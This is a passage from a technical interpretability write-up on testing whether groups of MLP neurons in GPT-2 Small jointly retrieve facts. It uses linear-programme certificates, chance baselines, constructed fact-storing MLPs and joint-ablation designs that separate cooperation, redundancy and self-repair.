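To see when V is zero, let λ be a probability distribution over the rivals, so that the λ_v are non-negative and add up to 1. The smallest of several margins equals the smallest weighted average one can form from them, so minimising over λ gives the same result as minimising over v. The averaged margin is linear in m and in λ, and von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows the maximum and minimum to change places. Once λ is fixed, the best weights are 1 for every neuron whose averaged margin is positive and 0 for the rest. This gives

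V = min over λ of Σ_i max(0, Σ_v λ_v d_iv)

If V is zero, some λ makes every term in the sum zero, which means that a fixed mix of rivals receives at least as much from every neuron as the answer does. The same holds for any sum of neurons, so for every subset, at least one rival in the mix matches or beats the answer. This λ is a certificate that proves the subset claim for that prompt and that way of reading the output.

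Section 2 describes the special case where λ puts all its weight on one token, so a single rival matches or beats the answer in every neuron. The margins of A, B and C show why a mix of rivals may be needed.

| Neuron | Over "Rome" | Over "the" | Over "blue" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| A + B + C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Including all three neurons gives a smallest margin of 3. With λ equal to 1/3 for each rival, every neuron's average margin is 1 and the sum is 3, so no choice of weights can do better and V = 3. If each neuron adds 7 to its own rival instead of 3, there is still no single rival that beats "Paris" in every neuron, since A adds nothing to "the" or "blue". But each neuron's average margin is then (−5 + 2 + 2)/3, or −1/3, so V is zero and no group of these neurons can put "Paris" first.

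Even a suboptimal λ is useful, because its sum is an upper limit on the margin of every group. If a solver returns a λ whose sum is 0.01, no group can have a margin above 0.01 logits. Checking this limit takes one weighted average per neuron and does not require trusting the solver.

The closest published work to this test is *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, by Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022). They tested whether any vector could make a model rank a given token first, without requiring the vector to be a sum of neuron outputs. Their linear programme was slow with more than 1,000 tokens, so they ran a quick approximate search first and used the exact method only for the tokens that the search could not resolve. The neuron test could start with a few dozen rivals, solve the programme, add any tokens that still beat the answer, and repeat.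 Leaving out rivals can never lower V, so if V reaches zero at any stage, it is also zero for the full vocabulary.

### From fractional weights to whole neurons

A positive V does not prove that a working group exists, because the best solution may include only a fraction of a neuron's output. Suppose neuron P scores the right answer 4 above "Rome" and 4 below "the", while neuron Q scores it 1 below "Rome" and 3 above "the". Neither neuron ranks the right answer first alone, and their summed output still puts it 1 below "the". Half of P's output plus all of Q's puts it 1 above both words, so V is 1 even though no set of whole neurons works.

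In GPT-2 Small, the layer's output has only 768 dimensions, and a standard result about linear programmes guarantees an optimal solution with at most 768 fractional weights. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 neurons are then fully in or out. One can repeatedly round the remaining weights at random, keeping each neuron with a probability equal to its weight, and check the resulting groups. On average, the margins match those of the fractional solution, and if V is large compared with the fractional neurons' individual margins, some group of whole neurons must succeed. If random rounding fails, a solver that must include or exclude each neuron entirely can determine whether a successful group exists, but it may take far longer.

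Limiting a group's size also requires such a solver. If the weights must add up to at most 1, the programme can still use more than one neuron. For example, giving A, B and C a weight of one third each meets that limit and produces a margin of 1, although none of them passes alone.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) solved a related problem with whole neurons. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. Finding the best k neurons is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For small k, they used an algorithm that adds constraints until it can prove that no other choice of k neurons does better. To save time, they first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between text with and without the property, so the proof covers only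 the remaining neurons. Because this filtering step tests each neuron separately, it could remove one that is useful only in combination with others.

They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their clearest example of neurons working together was the phrase "social security". Three neurons in the same early layer responded to it, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding their three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. As with A, B and C, adding works because the three neurons share one signal and make different errors.

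A probe measures what can be read from a layer's activations, which may differ from what the layer contributes to the prediction. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated individual neurons linked to a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, the model's answers barely changed. The researchers suggest that an earlier layer may have computed these facts or that several neurons may share the computation.

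They also caution that a successful group can have more than one explanation. A probe that needs several neurons to detect athletes may be combining separate neurons for different sports. One can test this by checking whether the neurons are active together. In a search over capitals, a group that works for both France and Italy might be two unrelated groups, one for each country. The sparsest group can also leave out neurons that duplicate its members, which one can find by removing the group and searching again.

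### Including the residual stream and several prompts

The test so far ranks the layer's output on its own, but an MLP can also correct an answer by changing the balance between tokens already in the residual stream. To include the stream, let s_v be the answer's lead over rival v before any of the layer's neurons are added. The group's margin over v becomes s_v + Σ_i m_i d_iv, and the same derivation gives

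V = min over λ of [Σ_v λ_v s_v + Σ_i max(0, Σ_v λ_v d_iv)]

V can now be negative, and if it is zero or below, no group can move the answer into first place from that stream. The leads s_v include the layer's constant vector b and the final LayerNorm's bias. Because σ does not scale the LayerNorm bias, the result is exact only for a fixed σ, and one should recompute σ for any group the search finds.

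Suppose the stream gives "Rome" a score of 10, "Paris" 9 and every other token 0, and the layer has a neuron that adds 1 to "Paris", subtracts 1 from "Rome" and adds 2 to some unrelated tokens. The neuron's own output ranks the unrelated tokens above "Paris", so the first version of the test gives V = 0. With the stream included, "Paris" leads "Rome" by 1 and the unrelated tokens by 8, so V = 1. But if the stream already ranked "Paris" first, even the empty group would pass, so a positive V is informative only for prompts where the stream alone does not rank the right answer first.

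Retrieval also requires the same group to work for more than one country. The programme can enforce this by giving each neuron one weight for all prompts and maximising the smallest margin over every prompt and rival. The certificate is then a mix of prompt and rival pairs. For example, put half of λ on "Paris" over "Rome" for the France prompt and half on "Rome" over "Paris" for the Italy prompt. Leaving out the stream and small differences in σ, neuron i's term is

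½ (h_i(France) − h_i(Italy)) w_i·(ũ_Paris − ũ_Rome) / σ

A neuron with the same activation on both prompts contributes nothing here, however strongly it favours "Paris". If every neuron's term is zero or negative, no fixed group can give the right answer for both countries. A group could still work for France alone, but it would not meet the definition of retrieval.

### How easily a search succeeds by chance

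Finding a group for one prompt is weak evidence, because groups that work by chance are common. If every group's top token were drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, about 94 of the layer's 4.7 million pairs of neurons would rank "Paris" first, as would about 96,000 triples. Real groups favour some tokens over others, so the true numbers could be much higher or lower, but many larger groups could still succeed by chance.

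The linear programme has even more freedom. With non-negative weights, the neurons can point the layer's output in any direction unless all their contributions lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. By a theorem of Wendel's, the probability that 3,072 random vectors in 768 dimensions all lie on one side is below 10^−170. The only other obstacle would be a token that could not rank first for any output direction. Grivas and colleagues found no such token in GPT-2, and their approximate search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average for the language models they tested. With random weights and 10,000 tokens, they expect that every token could rank first once the output has more than about 30 dimensions.

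If GPT-2's neurons were spread out like random vectors, V would therefore be positive for every token on every prompt. The unrestricted subset claim would then be false, but that would tell us nothing about facts. The trained neurons are not random, and a strong direction shared by most of them could change this result. Many are also almost inactive on any given prompt, so V might be positive but tiny. The size of V is more informative than its sign, but interpreting it requires a baseline.

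One baseline is to run the same search for wrong answers. On the France prompt, V for "Paris" should be larger than V for "Rome", "Madrid" and other capitals. This comparison alone could mislead, because some tokens are easier to rank first than others. Dugan and colleagues measured this difficulty for whole sets of output vectors, using the margin that the best possible output can achieve over the closest rivals. Their measure predicted, with an R² above 0.97, the size of MLP needed to store a set of facts. A token with many close neighbours may therefore have a low V for reasons unrelated to France. Comparing V for "Paris" on the France prompt with V for "Paris" on the Italy prompt largely removes this problem.

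A stricter version assigns the capitals to the wrong countries, for example Rome to France and Madrid to Italy, and searches for one group of neurons that produces all the wrong answers. If such a group is as easy to find as one for the true capitals, then finding a group for the true capitals is not evidence of stored facts.

Another control is to test the same group on held-out wordings. A group that works only because its errors happen to cancel on one wording will often fail on another. The group has to stay the same because a new search for each wording could find another group that works by chance.

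Limiting the group's size also helps. Suppose a group must rank the right capital above 14 others on each of 15 prompts. A group that ranked them at random would get all 15 right with probability 1 in 15^15, or about 1 in 4 × 10^17. The layer has about 2 × 10^15 groups of five neurons and 1.2 × 10^18 groups of six, so a perfect group of five would be surprising, but we would expect two or three perfect groups of six by chance alone. These estimates wrongly treat prompts and groups as independent, so the search for wrong capitals is a better guide to which sizes are surprising. Any penalty on size has a drawback, though, because a layer that spreads each fact over hundreds of neurons would fail a test restricted to small groups.

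Gurnee and colleagues needed a probe with about 1,024 neurons to tell false factual statements from true ones with 90 percent accuracy. They suspect that the probe detected a pattern of confusion after an unexpected word instead of a representation of falsehood. A large group of neurons may likewise separate "Paris" from "Rome" using some property of the prompts unrelated to capitals.

An untrained model is the most direct baseline for chance because it has learned no facts. Balogh used a randomly initialised GPT-2 to check his groups of co-active neurons. In the trained model, the closest pair of Core neurons was active together on 99.8 percent of the tokens on which at least one of them was active, compared with only 53 percent in the untrained model. He did not repeat the factual tests on the untrained model. If he had, any difference in the results might not have come from factual knowledge,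 because the two models also differ in the spread of their output vectors and activations. A closer comparison would keep the trained output vectors and randomly swap the activations among neurons, which preserves the sizes of the activations while breaking their link to the prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues used a similar idea to check whether neurons were the right units to study. They compared the 50 best neurons for each compound word with the 50 best random combinations of neurons, and the neurons were better predictors. If groups of random combinations worked as well as groups of neurons in a search for facts, the search would be evidence about the layer as a whole but not about its neurons.

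### MLPs built to store known facts

A test also needs a positive control, because a method that never detects retrieval would appear to confirm the subset claim. Researchers can build an MLP that stores known facts to serve as this control. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for constructing such an MLP without training. Each fact links an input vector, such as k_France, to an output vector, such as v_Paris. The MLP stores the facts if its output on every input has a larger dot product with the right output vector than with any other. The linear programme uses the same margin condition.

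Their MLP is gated. The weights that read the input are random, and all the information about facts is in the neurons' output vectors. The output vector of neuron r is a sum over all the stored facts:

w_r = Σ_j h_r(k_j) v_j

where v_j is the answer that belongs to input k_j. Each neuron therefore stores a little of every fact, in proportion to its own activation on that fact's input. This is a form of Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens the link between two things that are active together. When the input is k_France, neuron r adds

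h_r(k_France) w_r = h_r(k_France)² v_Paris + Σ_j h_r(k_France) h_r(k_j) v_j

where the sum now runs over the other facts. The first term contains a square, so it is never negative. The others can have either sign and tend to cancel across many neurons. A network with two neurons and three facts, using invented numbers and separate output directions for the three capitals, is enough to show this.

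| Neuron | Activation on France | On Italy | On Spain | Adds to Paris, Rome, Madrid on France | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1, 2, −2 | Rome |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1, −2, 2 | Madrid |
| 1 + 2 | | | | 2, 0, 0 | Paris |

Neither neuron alone gives the right answer for France, but their sum does, and the same two neurons give Rome for Italy and Madrid for Spain. On the France input, one neuron gives Paris margins of −1 and 3 over its two rivals, and the other gives the same margins in the opposite order. Adding both neurons gives a margin of 2 over each rival. An equal mix of the rivals also gives 2, so V = 2. Someone who tested only single neurons would conclude that this network does not retrieve the capital of France, even though it was built to do so.

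In larger networks, the errors do not cancel completely. For F facts, m neurons and vectors of d dimensions that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the smallest margin is at least about

1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where C is a constant. The 1 comes from the fact being recalled and the subtracted term from interference by the others. Adding facts therefore shrinks the margin, while adding neurons restores it. By varying F and m, a researcher could find out how small a margin a proposed test can detect before applying it to GPT-2.

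Storing facts this way also takes relatively few weights. A neuron in GPT-2 Small has 1,536 weights in its input and output vectors, so a layer with a separate neuron for each fact would use 1,536 weights per fact. In the spread-out construction, the number of weights for F facts grows only in proportion to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Dugan and colleagues cite studies in which trained language models also stored facts at about this rate. This evidence makes it less plausible that models store most facts in separate neurons, but it applies to whole models and does not show that any particular layer stores facts.

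*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, an MLP with three neurons for every possible pair of a subject and an answer, such as Jack and Boston. One neuron recalls the answer, another the relation, and the third the subject. Given Jack and "was born in", the answer neuron for Jack and Boston has an activation of 4 because it matches both inputs, while neurons that match only one have an activation of 1. This MLP recalls every fact correctly, and for each answer a single neuron passes the solo test. However, it needs 30,000 neurons for 100 subjects and 100 answers. A valid test for groups should detect retrieval in both constructions, while the solo test detects it reliably only in this one.

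Garcia and colleagues also tested a more realistic control by placing fact-storing MLPs inside a one-layer transformer. Attention passes the MLP a noisy version of the stored input, so a positive margin on the exact input does not guarantee a correct answer. The transformer's accuracy lagged until the margin was well above zero. A subset search run on clean stored inputs could therefore indicate retrieval where the complete model still fails.

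They also demonstrated a way to edit facts. They trained a one-layer transformer to name each book's author through a frozen MLP built to store those facts, then replaced only the MLP with one that stored different authors for some of the books. With 10 percent of the facts changed, the edited model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines correct new answers, unchanged answers for the other books and success on reworded prompts. Since replacing the MLP changed the answers, a test that found no retrieval in such an MLP would be wrong.

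In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to stop the transformer from memorising facts outside the MLP. Among other changes, they fixed some of the attention weights and removed the residual connections so that information could not bypass the MLP. In GPT-2, both attention and the residual connections can carry information around the MLP. A transformer without residual connections cannot be used to test whether a method distinguishes an MLP that retrieves an answer from one that amplifies an answer already in the residual stream. A control for that test would need a working residual stream and two sets of facts, one stored only in the MLP and the other supplied by attention.

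## Ablating neurons together: designs that separate cooperation, redundancy and compensation

In the last MLP, a group's effect is the sum of its neurons' direct contributions, apart from changes in σ. To measure the effect of a group in earlier layers, the experimenter has to change all the group's activations at once and recompute the rest of the model.

To test a group of 50 neurons in layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Small at the token "France", an experimenter first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" and saves every activation. In a third run, again on the France prompt, they overwrite the 50 activations at "France" with the values saved at "Italy". The model computes everything else from the changed residual stream, and the experimenter records how far the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" falls at "is". The experimenter has to overwrite the layer 5 neurons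 explicitly because those neurons read the output of layer 4 and might otherwise take values that belong to neither prompt.

Fifty more runs, each changing one neuron, measure the individual effects. Their sum is the expected joint effect if the neurons do not interact. Gradient methods take less compute, but a gradient gives a linear estimate, so the estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members. These methods therefore cannot be used to detect an interaction, and the joint effect must be measured in a separate forward pass.

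### Corrupting and restoring

The experiment above corrupts a group in a clean run to test whether the group is necessary, meaning that the other neurons cannot support the answer without it. The reverse experiment starts from the Italy prompt and restores the group's France activations, to test whether the group is sufficient to move the answer towards "Paris". Sufficiency here is relative to the rest of the run, because the Italy prompt already makes a capital a likely answer and the unchanged neurons still push the answer towards "Rome". The margin is therefore a better measure than the top token, which may stay "Rome" even when the group carries much of the information about France.

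Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a toy network that shows what each direction can miss. Two components send their outputs to a later unit, and corrupting a component sets its output to 0. They used attention heads, but the arithmetic is the same for two neurons, J and K. Write s for the sum of the two outputs, and ReLU(x) for the function that returns x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The later unit computes one of three functions:

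- AND: ReLU(s − 1), where J and K each send 1
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where J and K each send 1
- Additive: s, where J sends 1 and K sends 1.5

| Pair | Clean run | Corrupt J | Corrupt K | Corrupt both | Restore J | Restore K | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Corrupting one neuron at a time misses the OR pair, because either neuron alone can keep the output at 1. Restoring one at a time misses the AND pair, because neither neuron has any effect without the other. Either method detects the additive pair. Corrupting or restoring J and K together detects all three pairs, but single-neuron changes are still needed to tell the pairs apart.

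In this network, corrupting J leaves the same state as restoring K, so the two directions use the same four measurements. In a language model the measurements differ, because corrupting J in the France run leaves thousands of other neurons at their France values, while restoring K in the Italy run leaves them at their Italy values. A pair may therefore look redundant in one run and cooperative in the other.

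A neuron can also fail both tests and still be part of the mechanism. Suppose the model gives the right answer if J and K are both active or if L and M are both active. Corrupting J alone changes nothing because L and M are still active, and restoring J alone changes nothing because K is still corrupted. Restoring J and K together recovers the answer, and corrupting J and L together removes it.

The same limits apply to Balogh's two experiments on sets of 20 neurons. One zeroes the neurons, a corrupting test that can miss a set if other parts of the model can do the same job. The other copies activations from one country's prompt to another's. This is a restoring test, so it can miss a set that works only together with other parts of the model.

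A pass-or-fail score can make an additive pair look redundant, as with the units that Liu and colleagues turned off. It can also make an additive pair look cooperative. If "Paris" trails "Rome" by 1 without J and K, and each neuron shifts the difference by 0.75 in favor of "Paris", the model needs both neurons to answer "Paris", although their effects simply add.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 Small

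Chen and colleagues also looked for these patterns in circuits in GPT-2 Small, which are sets of connections that account for the model's behaviour on a task. A connection, or edge, carries the output of one component, such as an attention head or a whole MLP layer, to the input of a later one. Several edges into a component form an AND gate if all of them are necessary for its effect, an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and an ADDER gate if their effects add.

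None of the three tasks was factual recall. In one, indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The others were choosing a later year for the end of a war and matching a pronoun such as "themselves" to its subject. Chen and colleagues ran three search methods in both directions, corrupting and restoring, and kept the same number of edges in each direction, from 100 to 5,000. They labelled an edge AND if only the corrupting search found it, OR if only the restoring search found it, and ADDER if both did.

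They then checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR result follows partly from how the labels are assigned, since a corrupting search leaves out edges that do little when removed alone. The AND result is better evidence, because the labels do not guarantee that removing a second edge adds little.

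The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges depended on the search method. ACDC, which tries removing each edge in turn, found nearly equal numbers of the three. EAP, a gradient method, found far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning, which trains a mask over all the edges at once, found few AND or OR edges and many more ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues explain that EdgePruning judges edges separately, so each edge in a two-edge AND gate gets credit for only half the gate's effect. These figures therefore do not estimate how common each gate is in GPT-2 Small in general, and they do not apply to the neurons within an MLP.

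OR gates also make search results less stable. A corrupting search that removes edges one by one keeps only one edge of an OR gate, and the search order determines which. In EdgePruning, the choice depends on the mask's starting values. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds. EdgePruning's 5,000-edge circuits for the Mary and John task differed from one another by about 510 more edges, on average, when it used only the corrupting direction than when it used both. A group of neurons found by one corrupting search may likewise be only one of several that would work.

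AND gates usually combined heads with different functions, whereas OR gates usually combined heads with the same function. Chen and colleagues did not test whether neurons follow this pattern. If so, an AND gate might combine neurons that recognise two parts of a name, and an OR gate might combine several neurons that recognise the same country.

### How the replacement value changes the result

The table above uses 0 as the corrupted value. Suppose instead that J and K each have an activation of 1 on the France prompt and average 0.6 over prompts about other capitals. Replacing both with this average gives s = 1.2, so the OR output stays at 1. Zero ablation would show that the pair is necessary, while mean ablation, which keeps the activity common to all capitals, would show no effect. For the AND pair, replacing only J gives s = 1.6 and an output of 0.6, so the measured effect is 0.4 instead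 of the 1 measured with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and compared the final LayerNorm's scale σ before and after ablation, on the tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. Zero ablation reduced σ on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 percent and resample ablation on 90.66 percent. A smaller σ enlarges the remaining logits, so part of the apparent compensation for the missing head may come from the choice of replacement value.

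The choice of replacement can also change how components rank. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 Small by their individual ablation effects to try to find eight known backup heads. With zero ablation, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. This rose to 69 percent with resample ablation and 75 percent with mean ablation. Their own method, which remeasures each head after removing others, scored 94 to 97 percent with every replacement they tried.

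*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing activations with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss. This cannot give a higher average loss than zero or mean ablation on the same prompts, so it gives a cautious estimate of a group's importance. For a group, the constants must be optimised jointly. If J and K form an OR pair, any constant works for J while K is intact, so optimising J alone doesn't determine which value to use when both are replaced. The prompts should also cover many countries, because if they were all about France, the best constants could reproduce the France activations and the ablation would remove nothing.

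### When later components respond

An ablation can have little effect because other neurons were already doing the same job, or because later components changed what they do. The second case, self-repair, is a form of compensation rather than redundancy. Holding later components at their original values distinguishes the two. In this table, 1 means that the model gives the right answer, and K is in a later layer than J.

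| Relation between J and K | Clean run | Remove J | Remove J and hold K at its clean value | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy: both are active and either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compensation: K becomes active only without J | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy and compensation give the same result as each other when J is removed alone, and also when J and K are removed together. They differ only in the run that holds K fixed.

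Neurons in the same MLP layer and at the same position cannot compensate for each other in this way, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. When Balogh zeroed neurons in the last MLP at the end of the prompt, only the final LayerNorm could respond. His result may still reflect redundancy within the layer. When he ablated attention heads, however, neurons in the last MLP could have responded and hidden part of the loss.

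Self-repair first became known through attention heads. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small completes the Mary and John sentence. When they removed the heads that normally copy the right name, "backup" heads copied it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues found a similar response on factual prompts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lowered the top token's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

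Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backups. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without it. They speculate that training may occasionally damage parts of a network even without dropout, which would favour models that can cope with the loss.

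Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose above its original value. They estimated that LayerNorm alone made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where that contribution was largest, though they treat this figure as rough.

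### Removing three heads and their backups

Gong and colleagues jointly ablated the attention heads that complete the Mary and John sentence. They started with the three primary heads, which write the correct name, and the eight documented backups. In the intact model, the logit for "Mary" was 2.57 higher than the logit for "John".

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
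| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either set alone lowers the lead by only about 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.30. That is nearly twice the sum of the eleven single effects, whereas the joint effect for random sets of the same size was roughly the sum of their single effects. If we treat each of the two sets as a single unit, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half the original lead, so other parts of the model also support the answer.

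Holding the backups fixed shows how much of this is compensation. With the primary heads removed, Gong and colleagues fixed the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the backups completely instead lowered it by 1.02, from 1.30 to 0.28. By this arithmetic, the backups' response to the loss accounts for 0.57, and the output they were already producing accounts for the other 0.45.

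Heads outside the documented set also responded. The primary heads had directly contributed 2.52 to the margin. After their removal, the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads went from lowering the right name's margin by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Removing only the documented backups would therefore leave about half of the heads' response in place.

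To find backups, Gong and colleagues compared each head's effect in the intact model with its effect after removing the primary heads. They measured an effect by the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability and averaging over prompts. If D(u) is the effect of removing head u from the intact model and D(u | S) its effect when the primary set S is already gone, they ranked heads by

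D(u | S) − D(u)

A simple model explains why D(u) may not be enough. Let q be 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and let b be 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is not. The output is

q + (1 − q)b

With q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup has no effect and its gradient is zero. The same would be true of a component that never matters. With q = 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup destroys the answer. Gong and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that single-component measurements on the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof does not assume that the component is an attention head, so it also applies to neurons.

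They also prove that the change in head u's effect on the logits after removing S is the sum of every interaction between u and one or more members of S. If S contains three primary heads, the sum has seven terms, made up of three pair interactions, three triple interactions and one interaction among all four heads. Comparing u's effect before and after removing S gives this sum without measuring each term, although terms of opposite sign can cancel.

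Four of the top eight heads in their ranking were documented backups. To check that this was not a general response to damage, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that did similar damage at similar depth. Removing the 16 closest matches did not reveal the backups. The average score was 40 percent, where chance is 50 percent, compared with 94 percent for the true set. Holding LayerNorm's scale at its original values raised the true set's score to 98 percent, so rescaling did not create the result.

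The method was less accurate on a wider range of behaviours. In eleven of the twelve tests in GPT-2 Small, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of how much each head repaired, but the average rank correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. This is reasonable evidence that the score tracks repair in general, but weak evidence that it can identify the right heads for an unfamiliar task.

### What experiments have found for MLP neurons

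The eleven components in the experiment above are attention heads. Gong and colleagues checked that their code also runs on 96 groups of MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they report no results for these groups. They grouped neurons with neighbouring index numbers, so the neurons in a group may not have related functions.

There is better evidence that MLP neurons help compensate for the loss of attention heads. Rushing and Nanda removed one late attention head in each of four models, including GPT-2 Small, and measured how each neuron in the last MLP responded. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Many such neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the head was removed.

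Different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40 percent of the last layer's neurons change slightly, in ways that mostly cancel out. A list of backup neurons chosen from one set of prompts might therefore miss most of the repair on another set.

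These experiments removed heads and observed neurons. Removing neurons has produced results that fit either redundancy or compensation. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, for example, the answer became much less probable only when the last cluster of neurons was removed. The clusters spanned several layers, so later ones could have responded to the loss of earlier ones. Repeating the test with the remaining clusters held at their clean values would show whether they did.

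### How a joint ablation can mislead

A large drop in the right answer's score does not show that the group stores the fact, because removing enough neurons impairs almost anything the model does. Gong and colleagues removed the primary attention heads and their documented backups, and the model still chose the right name 71 percent of the time. When they removed eight heads chosen by a gradient method instead of the backups, this fell to 18 percent, but the model's predictions on unrelated text also changed about five times as much. A test of a group thought to store a fact should therefore also measure the damage to ordinary text, and compare the group with random groups that have the same number of neurons and similar output lengths.

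Replacing many activations at once can also produce a combination that no text would cause. Suppose J has an activation of 2 on half of all prompts and K has an activation of 2 on the other half. The average of each is 1, but the model never has both at 1. If both are set to their averages, a later neuron that responds to their combination may behave in a way that is uninformative about normal text. Drawing each neuron's replacement from a different prompt causes the same problem. Taking all the replacements from one prompt preserves the relations within the group, but the results vary widely with the prompt chosen, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm fixed, and suspect that some apparent self-repair is a by-product of such unusual states.

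Removing a group of neurons together measures only their net effect, so the effects of neurons that support the answer and neurons that oppose it can cancel. In the last MLP, each neuron's direct contribution shows whether it supports or opposes the answer. In earlier layers, the sign of each neuron's total effect is a less reliable guide, because a neuron with a substitute may show no effect when removed alone.

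A component that opposes an earlier one can also look redundant with it. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the earlier component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Removing the later one alone raises the logit by 0.7x. The two single effects predict a rise of 0.4x, but removing both components lowers the logit by 0.3x. The joint loss is greater than the single effects predict, as with the backup heads, even though the later component never supports the answer. The sign of the later component's single effect distinguishes the two cases, because removing a backup would not raise the right answer's score.

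## Measuring every subset of a small group

Ablating a group of neurons together gives the group's net effect but doesn't show how each neuron contributes to it. An experimenter can find out by intervening on every subset of the group. This is only practical for small groups, because twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, and twenty have more than a million.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applies this method to groups of 12 MLP neurons in four language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The paper responds to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability research company. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, while it answered a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons and 0.91 without 18 random neurons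 from the same layers. The group affects the answer, but removing only four of its neurons might have had the same effect, and so might removing a different four.

### The procedure

Yavuz measures the margin of the right answer over one chosen alternative. His procedure has seven steps.

1. Make a shortlist. Estimate each neuron's effect by multiplying the planned change in its activation by the gradient of the margin, then measure the leading neurons one at a time. Keep the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
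2. Intervene on each subset S at the last token and record Δ(S), the drop in the margin from its clean value m₀.
3. Fit an additive model, in which Δ(S) is a constant slope times the sum of the single-neuron effects. A slope of 1 and an R² of 1 would mean that the neurons do not interact.
4. Compute the interaction Δ(ij) − Δ(i) − Δ(j) for each of the 66 pairs.
5. List the minimal sufficient sets. These are subsets whose effect exceeds a threshold and which contain no smaller subset that also exceeds it.
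6. Count the pairs of minimal sets that share no neuron.
7. Apply the same 12 neurons to reworded prompts and to other questions.

Here, a set of neurons is "sufficient" if changing them produces the effect while the rest of the model stays intact. Those neurons might not produce any answer by themselves.

In his first version of the fifth step, Yavuz checked only whether a set stopped working when he removed any one neuron. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a small logic circuit in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to show why that check is too weak. The circuit's six components output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Combining all six outputs with ⊕ gives x₂, because equal outputs cancel. A set of components works if combining its outputs also gives x₂.

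| Type of minimal set | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks the set | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks the set | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set works | 1 |

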